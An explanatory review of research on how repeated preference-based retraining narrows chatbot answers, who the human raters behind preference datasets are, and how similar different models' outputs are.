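A chatbot's answers can also narrow while everyone's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of this research, was motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that new models learn from. In the paper's mathematical version, a model produces K candidates, a curator picks one by the Bradley-Terry rule, and the next model learns to reproduce the picks. "Self-consuming" refers to this training on a model's own output.

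With a very large pool, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a single curator scores the secular reply ln 1.5 higher than the religious one, the gap from the 60/40 example, each round multiplies the odds of the secular reply by 1.5. Ten rounds turn a 50/50 split into roughly 98/2.

| Rounds of picking and retraining | Secular replies, very large pool | Secular replies, pairs |
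|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 74% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

The last column applies the same rule with K = 2. Narrowing is slower because many pairs contain two replies of the same kind, so the curator's preference between kinds has no effect on them. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that, with very large pools, t rounds have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t, so ten mild rounds are equivalent to one aggressive round at β = 0.1. A company could use a strong penalty every time, see only a small change from each model to the next, and still lose the minority's reply.

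The rounds compound only if each one starts from the model the last one produced. If the company returned to the same evenly split base model each time and trained it with β = 1 on new comparisons, every version would split 60/40. Earlier models' tendencies could still carry over through the candidate answers or through chatbot text in the base model's training data, but less directly.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated retraining without outside data eventually puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers that the first model could produce. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the score favoured aeroplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the score favoured images that a classifier recognised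 with high confidence, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because some classes are easier to recognise. A score that isn't based on viewpoint could presumably favour one viewpoint in the same way, for instance if raters liked short replies and secular replies tended to be shorter.

The estimate assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, which could make it too high or too low. If using the chatbot raised the share who prefer the secular reply from 60% to 70%, each round with a large pool would multiply the odds by 2.3 instead of 1.5. If people grew tired of hearing the same thing and split 50/50, the odds would stop changing, but religious replies would not regain their lost share until a majority preferred them.

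### When an owner and a public choose in turn

A company filters its model's training data before the public sees the model, and the public then decides which outputs to upvote and share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated two-step process. The company picks from the model's outputs and the model retrains on those picks. The public then picks from the new outputs, and these picks join the data for the next round. In this process, both sides choose by the Bradley-Terry rule and never change their preferences. Retraining copies the selected mix perfectly, and the original human data shrinks to a negligible share.

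The long-run outcome depends on how far the two sides' favourite answers overlap.

If both sides give their top score to the same answers, only those answers survive, and all others disappear exponentially fast. Answers that tie for the top score keep their relative proportions from the first model. Falahati and colleagues call this outcome a "consensus trap" and suggest that a healthy system may need some disagreement.

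Under **partial agreement**, the AI ends up giving only replies that both the owner and the public like. Suppose the owner likes all secular replies equally, whatever their length, and the public likes all short replies equally, whether secular or religious. The AI ends up giving short secular replies. It stops giving long secular replies, which the owner liked, and short religious ones, which the public liked. So disagreement doesn't preserve variety in this mathematical model either.

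If the owner and the public have no favourite replies in common, the owner sets the limits on what the model says. For example, if the owner's favourites are all secular and the public's are all religious, the model ends up with secular replies, and the public only influences which ones.

The result that the owner wins is less robust than the other two. Suppose that each side's picks fully replaced the training data in turn and that the pools were very large. One cycle would then multiply each answer's probability by exp(owner's score + public's score). The order in which the two sides picked would not matter, and the answers that eventually remained would be those with the highest total score, possibly a compromise that neither side liked best. The owner therefore has an advantage only if its picks affect the model more directly than the public's do. That may well be realistic, since companies,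 not users, control the training.

Falahati and colleagues tested the process on points in a plane and on sentences from GPT-2, where the two sides preferred different word counts. In the sentence test where those preferences did not overlap, the length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in the set-up but three to four in the results, so this outcome supports the owner's dominance only if the second range is correct.

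They also proved an impossibility theorem. Unless the owner and the public have exactly the same favourites, the process cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- **Full coverage:** answers that only the owner likes best and answers that only the public likes best both keep a lasting share.
- **Symmetric influence:** if the owner and the public swapped preferences, the outcome would be the same.
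- **Independence from the start:** the outcome does not depend on how often the first model gave each answer, provided that it could give all of them.

The theorem assumes that the company adds no outside data, although adding some could preserve options that only one side favours. It also treats the public as one person with a single set of scores, so it represents a 60/40 split in the public as that person's mild preference.

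### When a split public keeps both kinds of answer

A 60/40 vote can come from people who waver between two answers or from two firm camps, and repeated selection can have very different outcomes in the two cases. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) modeled selection by two preferences, with one chosen at random, at fixed odds, for each selection. They proved that with large pools of candidate replies and sufficiently distinct preferences, the model keeps producing both kinds of answer in proportions close to those odds, without any fresh data. For example, suppose believers make 40% of the selections and pick a religious reply from any pool that contains one. If the pools are large enough, religious replies remain about 40% of the picks.

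Small pools weaken this protection, because many of them contain no religious reply at all. For firm preferences and two kinds of reply, the paper's update rule gives these long-run results:

| Candidates shown each time | Religious replies in the long run, if 40% of raters firmly want them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 32% |
| Very many | 40% |

In this simple case, where users choose among K candidate replies, a minority's reply survives only if the minority makes more than 1/K of the selections. Side-by-side comparisons show two replies, so the minority would need more than half of the selections, however strongly people hold their views. Showing four independently drawn candidates instead of two would lower the threshold to 25%, which would be enough for a 40% minority's reply to survive but not a 20% minority's.

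Small pools may help explain the results of the image experiments in the same paper. With two preferences in equal proportions, the model kept a fair mix of classes. When one preference governed 30% of selections or less, the mix became about as narrow as with a single preference. Preferences that lie close together don't produce a lasting mixture either. In a test on points in a plane, the model converged on a compromise between the two preferred spots when they were close enough together.

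The protection also disappears if the company fits an ordinary reward model to the choices. The reward model reduces 60 firmly secular users and 40 firm believers to a single score gap of 0.41, and ten rounds of selection by that score from a large pool again produce a 98/2 split. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow raters to differ and still find collapse when no outside data comes in. In their model, a rater's taste varies independently from one candidate to the next, so the differences average out into one score. The model therefore does not cover a believer who prefers every religious reply in the pool.

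Random selection can also come close to meeting all three conditions of the impossibility theorem. If two equally common and sharply different preferences each have one favourite answer, and the pools are very large, each favourite ends up with about half the probability, regardless of how the first model behaved. The theorem applies to an owner and a public who filter one after the other, not to every way of sharing control. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis that combines the two analyses, likewise concludes that the order in which preferences are applied can matter as much as which preferences are present.

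### How much fresh data prevents collapse

Real training also uses data that the previous chatbot did not write. Zhao and colleagues represent this by building each new model from a fraction α of reference data and a fraction 1 − α of selected answers. They prove that if each answer is selected from K candidates, the process settles on one stable mix when α exceeds (K − 1)/K. The proof therefore requires more than half the data to come from the reference when there are two candidates, and more than three-quarters when there are four. It doesn't imply collapse below those levels, where the outcome is an open question.

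With a very large pool, any positive fraction is enough, as long as the top-scoring answers had some probability at the start. Their formula for the stable mix can be applied to the single curator, with a gap of ln 1.5 and reference data that is half secular and half religious.

| Reference data in each round | Religious replies in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 24% |
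| 50% | 41% |

A little fresh data keeps minority replies from disappearing completely, but their share stays small. A process can stop changing and still be very narrow. The result depends on what the reference data contains. If only 5% of it is religious, a 10% dose leaves religious replies at about 1.3%. The theory also allows the reference data to be the first model's own output, which would preserve that model's habits and not necessarily what the public wants.

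In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, when real images made up two-thirds of the training mix, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose. However, in experiments on the same images, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not an adequate defence against people who deliberately made misleading selections.

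Other companies' models may not be a source of fresh data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's outputs. If both receive enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point. But giving one model more human-selected data can eventually make its answers worse by its own users' standards, because the effect passes through the other model and back. For an isolated model, more selection always improves the answers by that measure.

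Outside evidence loses its influence in the lock-in model. Users keep taking their own measurements, but these add a constant amount of evidence while the confidence echoed through the loop grows exponentially. In the retraining models, fresh data keeps its influence because it makes up a constant share of each round's data. A company that reserves a fixed share of its training data for human sources is closer to the retraining models.

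This protection assumes that the fresh data is independent of the model. People who have used a chatbot for years may write and choose differently because of it, even when no AI is helping them. If so, a company could keep the proportion of human data constant while that data gradually became less varied.

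## Surveys of what people prefer, and records of whose preferences are collected

A company can protect minority replies by adding fresh human data to each round of training, but only if people still want different things and the company asks the people whose preferences differ. Surveys can show whether people disagree about a chatbot's answers, but who the raters are determines whether that disagreement reaches the training data. Several research teams have recorded in detail who the raters are, while companies have published much less.

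### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, who gave the example of the bereaved user, compared people's preferences with how models usually respond to the same prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race.

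The team described people's choices using two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (an emphasis on religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride) to secular-rational values (an emphasis on reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (a priority on economic and physical security, which tends to go with distrust of outsiders) to self-expression values (support for environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in decisions).

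A pilot with about 200 people per country suggested that these two dimensions matter for chatbots too. Participants judged prepared answers and wrote some of their own. The dimensions separated their preferences more clearly than the alternatives the team tried, individualism and views on gender roles.

For the main survey, the team chose 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "What are some productivity hacks?". Each participant saw a random 20 of them and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer, which Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B wrote without any instruction about values. About 70% of the prompts used one of the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

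Secular-rational answers scored 1, balanced answers 0.5 and traditional answers 0, and each participant's score was the average across their answers. The other dimension worked the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. The main analysis excluded choices of the default answer. In all five countries, the scores had a single peak around the balanced midpoint, and a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions.

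The team then had 21 open and commercial models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards secular-rational or self-expression values than the balanced answer did. Its judgements matched the team's hand labels 80–84% of the time on the first dimension and 88–91% on the second. In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational, self-expressive quadrant.

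The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. So 41% is a share of people, and the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike what the models wrote. The count can include people who don't resemble any single model, because the two lowest scores may come from different models.

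In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way as in English but were more spread out. In Hindi, some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values. When the team asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, its English answer emphasized the value of inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi answer focused on free access, accuracy and saving time. A preference dataset collected only in English would miss any variety a model shows in other languages.

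### How much of the spread could be chance

Llama-3.3-70B wrote the default answer without instructions about values. It wrote the other three under instructions to reflect different values, and the team then selected and labelled them, so even a question about productivity hacks became a choice between values. The survey can therefore show that people pick different answers when offered them, but not how often they would have asked for those answers. The paper notes that participants may have chosen for reasons unrelated to the two dimensions, and that they were judging replies to prompts they hadn't written.

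Leaving out the default answer matters more, because it was very popular. Someone choosing at random would pick it 25% of the time, but Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The team excluded these choices because the default usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side, which gave that side two of the four options. When an appendix repeats the analysis with the default included, scores move towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still lean towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular-rational stays balanced.

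The exclusion therefore hides how well the default answer did, but it doesn't create the diversity. Americans chose the model's default answer most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models please only a minority. Perhaps people found it less slanted than answers written to represent a value. The default was much less popular in India, where participants read either the original English or a professional Hindi translation, not Hindi written by Llama.

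Chance is a more serious problem. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, or about seven on each if they were split equally. Someone who picks at random among the traditional, balanced and secular-rational answers will average 0.5 in the long run, but their score over seven prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.15. A population of such people would form a single hump around the midpoint, with some in every quadrant, which matches the paper's description of its participants. With the default choices removed, the average American has only about three answers per dimension, and chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.24.

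People choosing at random could come close to the 41% figure. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint of both scales, 35% of random choosers would clear both minimums over seven prompts per dimension, and 40% would over three. Their results would also be similar across countries, as the real participants' results were. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. That may be right, but noise would have the same effect.

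The appendices on the survey cover the default answer, other languages and the randomness of the models' sampling. They don't compare participants with random choosers or test whether each person's score is reliable. A simple test would score each person twice, on two halves of their prompts, and check whether the same people lean the same way both times. The popularity of the default shows that participants weren't choosing at random among all four answers, but their remaining choices could still be largely noise.

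The human and model scores also aren't quite on the same scale. A model gets a full point if its answer leans slightly further toward one end of a dimension than the balanced answer does, whereas a person gets it only by choosing an answer written for that end. The models could write long answers, with more room to mention themes such as inclusion, while participants compared answers of two or three sentences. Both differences could make models look further from people than they are.

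None of this affects the finding about the models alone. When the team drew four answers independently from a model, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average and a survival answer 30%. Many religious or security-minded raters would therefore have had no such answer to choose. The survey doesn't show how many would have chosen one. In other studies, researchers have asked people more directly what they want.

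### What people ask for in their own words

The forerunner of this survey is PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models from 2023 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The team recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants chose their own topics, but the team asked each of them for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived.

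Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. Kirk and colleagues found that these later pairs were more alike in style and content than the opening answers and received closer ratings. A company that draws every candidate answer from its own model would mostly collect comparisons like these later pairs.

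Before talking to any model, participants also rated how much various qualities mattered to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, and people largely agreed about them. The importance of a model being aligned with their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People therefore differ over how much a chatbot's values matter, as well as over what those values should be. These ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers, so questionnaires about principles and ratings of actual answers can't replace each other.

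PRISM also asked everyone to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these 1,500 descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by warmth or friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

Even truthfulness turned out to mean several things. Some people wanted facts from reliable institutions, others wanted every side of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, and a smaller group wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness suppressed. A rater from each group could click on the "more truthful" answer and mean something different by it. Two other topics divided people openly:

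| Topic | Share who mentioned it | Of those, in favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should seem human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| The AI should have guardrails | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The low percentages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look. Participants wrote about 40 words on average and mentioned whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't ask for politeness may have taken it for granted. Coding such answers also takes judgement. When two people independently coded the same sample, their agreement had a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

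Religion hardly appears in the responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded only five people as asking for devoutness and one as asking for attention to spiritual life, although one participant did want "responses that align with my religious viewpoints". Many bereaved people may still welcome a religious reply. Few people would think of it while writing general rules for an AI, and many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A company relying on open questions would therefore probably never learn of the demand.

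The wish most directly relevant to a feedback loop is that AI shouldn't influence people. About 18% of respondents objected to an AI that pushes a view or carries a bias, and many said they wanted to make their own decisions. Among those who named a bias, some complained of a Western or white male outlook and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

People don't always choose the answers that fit their stated preferences. In 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. The sample is tiny, and today's models make fewer errors, but it shows how raters who value truth can still train a model to be less truthful when they can't check the facts.

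Two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to find out how much their individual differences mattered in practice. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model, another had a description of the user in its prompt, a third was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and a fourth was trained to adapt to each person's own ratings. People preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

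One reading is that people want broadly similar things from a chatbot, at least if the pool of raters is diverse. Pooled training can also learn that different prompts call for different answers, which accounts for some differences between people even when nobody records them. But the median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, which is little data for learning a person's values. If most of those comparisons contained no answer the person really wanted, the personal version could not have learned what that answer was.

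### Twenty-five raters on the same answer

In most preference datasets, only one person judges the replies to each prompt. If that person picks a secular reply, the record doesn't show whether everyone else would have agreed or half would have chosen differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead collected 25 independent judgements per item. They used 50 open-ended prompts from real users, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, raters scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements.

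Raters often disagreed. For some pairs of answers, their ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yet the same paper shows that different models tend to give very similar answers to such prompts.

The disagreement may reflect weak preferences rather than a clash of values. If two metaphors are about equally good, raters with no strong feelings will split much as if they had tossed coins. Asking 25 people once each can't show which of them have firm preferences, so researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly or about many related prompts. A sample of 25 is also too small to measure a split precisely, since the margin of error on 60% would be about 19 percentage points.

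Jiang and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores tracked average human ratings. They tested scores from six leading reward models and four AI judges, and scores based on the probability that 56 language models assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well on answers that divided raters and on answers that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to developers training such systems mostly on examples with a clear winner.

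Part of the drop would happen with any scoring system. When answers have nearly the same average rating, small errors in those averages change their order, and correlations fall. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 ratings has a typical error of 0.2, which can easily exceed the real difference between two good answers. Near-ties are still a practical concern, because a reward model has to give one of two equally popular answers the higher score, and training then favours that answer even though people had no collective preference for it.

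### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

Companies also consult the public about the documents that guide their models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec. As in the five-country survey, the team prepared the answers to express different opinions.

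OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of answers, the agreement is substantial, since random rankings would reach 50%. But it is agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. As OpenAI acknowledges, developers had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what earlier raters liked rather than from the text. The average also combines subjects on which almost everyone agrees with the few on which people disagree, where a narrowing of values would do the most harm.

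A researcher and an automated system each looked for patterns in the disagreements the survey found and proposed new wording. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. According to a brief news item, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the updated guidance concerned political content. OpenAI considered only preferences that the crowd shared, so a view that 20% of participants firmly held could appear throughout the data without becoming a proposal. OpenAI also didn't go back to participants to ask whether the new wording matched what they meant.

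*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up based on the same participants, shows how such views disappear. It contains around 15,000 criteria that people rated or wrote for judging answers to 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. The team says the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

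One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included one for giving relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter list has neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. These are all reasonable, but someone reading only the shorter list would not know that people had disagreed about how to handle religion.

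The standard test didn't detect the loss. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The full criteria correctly predicted which of two answers ranked higher in the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, and the shorter list did so 76% of the time. For individual raters, both were right a little over 60% of the time. A list that drops minority criteria can still predict an average well, because the average also gives those criteria little weight. The new answers were also rewrites of the crowd's earlier favourite, so the test contained few answers that only a minority would have liked.

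### From 115 raters to 3,603

Most people in these surveys are not the ones whose choices have trained chatbots. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, who had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that OpenAI then reduced these judgements to a single reward signal. Raters who follow a company's criteria contribute fewer of their own values than raters who say which answers they like, so the company's values count for more.

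Zhang and colleagues compare two earlier public datasets with Community Alignment, the one they built after their survey.

| | Anthropic's early dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Can users of the data tell raters apart? | No | Yes | Yes |
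| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Even 115 overstates the breadth of Anthropic's dataset, since 28 people supplied most of the judgements, averaging more than 3,000 comparisons each. If one of them strongly preferred answers with caveats, that could have affected thousands of comparisons, and nobody using the data could trace it because the records don't show who made which choice.

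PRISM and Community Alignment both link each choice to a profile of the rater. Community Alignment adds prompts that many people judged, so researchers can see disagreement directly. Its team sampled candidate answers to differ in the values they express, and told raters to use their personal preferences and ignore what "the company or others might value".

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. They bring their own questions, but no one has selected them to match any population, so even a million votes would only show what people who enjoy testing chatbots prefer.

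A few raters are enough where people who know a culture agree about it. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) recruited two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers to rate answers about their cultures, on subjects such as customs and proverbs. Nine other speakers rated a sample of the answers, and their ratings agreed closely with the first group's. Training on this data improved models' answers about those cultures more than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times larger. But so few raters can't represent their compatriots on questions that divide them, such as how much to say about God to someone in mourning.

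Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale find little transparency about how model providers currently carry out this kind of training. OpenAI has published the countries, demographics and answers of its survey participants, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such consultations as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. But those participants ranked prepared answers to help OpenAI revise a document, and their demographics don't describe the paid raters and users whose preferences go into reward models.

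### When a balanced panel has unbalanced views

Researchers often try to make a panel representative by matching it to the public on age, gender and ethnicity. This guarantees that the panel's balance of values also matches the public's only if the raters in each group think like the rest of that group.

Suppose that half the public is under 45, and that 30% of this group and 50% of older people would prefer a religious reply to their grief, which is 40% overall. A company recruits equal numbers of raters from each age group, but it finds them online, mostly among secular city-dwellers, and only 15% of the younger raters and 25% of the older ones want the religious reply. The panel matches the public on age, but only 20% of its members want a religious reply, half the share among the public.

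Something similar is visible in Community Alignment. The team had set out to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but fell short. In India, for example, 69% of raters were men. The team recruited a second wave from underrepresented groups and then picked out subsets that were balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. For the United States, the result looks like this:

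| | All 672 US raters | Balanced subset of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 12% | 18% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 7% | 14% |
| Women | 44% | 45% |
| Some graduate study or a graduate degree | 42% | 41% |
| Left-leaning | 33% | 34% |
| Right-leaning | 17% | 15% |

Balancing by age, gender and ethnicity brought in more older and Hispanic raters, as intended, but left the mix of education levels almost unchanged. Raters on the left had outnumbered those on the right by about two to one, and balancing increased that ratio slightly. Zhang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the balanced subset as fully representative.

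The imbalances had practical causes that probably affect other companies too. People over 55 struggled with the rating software, and some needed help by video call. All instructions were in English, even for raters who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. The team also removed more than 350 raters who failed quality checks, which is sensible but may favor people who are comfortable explaining themselves in writing.

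Demographic balance helps when a group's views differ from everyone else's, and it helps more when the difference is larger. In their exploratory analysis of PRISM, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth or friendliness. If that gap held elsewhere, cutting the share of men on a panel from 69% to 50% would raise the share of members asking for warmth by only about 2.4 points. Differences within each group are usually far larger than that.

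Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI raters can stand in for people by having GPT-4o act as each returning PRISM participant, using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the humans did, but they were poor at predicting what a particular person would choose. They also brought up different topics and were much more alike than the people they simulated. A panel that used AI raters to fill in for missing groups could therefore match census demographics exactly and still contain less disagreement than a panel of real people.

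A more direct check would be to ask raters about their values and compare the answers with a national survey. PRISM recorded participants' religion and their own descriptions of their values, so collecting this information is feasible. A company that found too few religious raters could recruit more or give more weight to the ones it had. But extra weight can't add views that no rater holds, and if a group is very small, it makes the result depend heavily on a few people.

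## Measurements of how alike different models' answers are

Someone who dislikes how one chatbot consoles people can try another company's. A company that wants its raters to see more varied answers could include some from other companies' models, as the PRISM team did. Both remedies work only if different companies' models give different answers. In the five-country survey, 21 models leaned much the same way on two value dimensions, at least in English. Most other researchers have measured how similar the answers are in wording or ideas, which is simpler.

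### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* by Jiang and colleagues, who also collected the 25 ratings per answer. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and chose 100 for their main test. In the part they report in most detail, 25 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of randomness.

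To compare this many answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats each list as an arrow and is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Answers to two unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from a Chinese and an American company, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth, although models from the same company are more likely to share training data.

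### Different ideas can have similar scores

Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a rough length, so they will score far above 0.2 whatever ideas they contain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared 43 models' answers with them. They found the pairs in two ways, by having Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea and by grouping the embeddings into clusters.

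| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the clusters | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs from the same model, in the original paper | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers share an idea. Even so, the original pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This suggests that a model often repeats an idea, but it doesn't show that models repeat ideas more than people do. If a hundred people were asked for a metaphor about time, many would also compare it to a river, and pairs of their answers would presumably score above 0.8 more often than pairs selected for being different.

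The excess similarity is also between answers from the same model. The embedding evidence for similarity between different companies' models is weaker. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and the average similarity between two models was as low as 0.71, so the least similar models score about what one would expect from different ideas on the same subject.

Labeling the answers by metaphor gives a clearer picture. In the original paper's main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than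 a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original data, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. So the second cluster disappears, but one dominant metaphor and a scattering of rare ones are hardly more varied than two clusters.

Among the newer answers that gave a single metaphor for time, 85% chose a river. If every model did so equally often, answers from two companies' models would both be river metaphors about 72% of the time, and asking a second company's model would rarely give a user a different metaphor. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. On average across the topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that Claude could classify. At that level, two randomly chosen answers have different main ideas more than half the time.

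Neither team has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so models may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from online workers but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The two teams also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to add variety, but much of the repetition remained, so they called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, and tested rewordings of the request instead. The strongest rewordings, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. But the share of answers that Claude couldn't classify roughly doubled,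 and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the two clusters more cautiously, as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional picture. They also acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline, and treat sampling methods as part of the solution. In making these changes, they concede much of the criticism about measurement. The changes do not affect the finding that models repeat themselves, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced, with an average similarity of 0.805 within each of the 15 models they tested.

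### What readers and models think is important

A different task does allow a comparison with people. Glasp runs a service that lets readers highlight passages on web pages. Two of its researchers, Nakayashiki and Watanabe, collected 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents for *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026). They then asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank every sentence in those documents by importance, and kept the top fifth.

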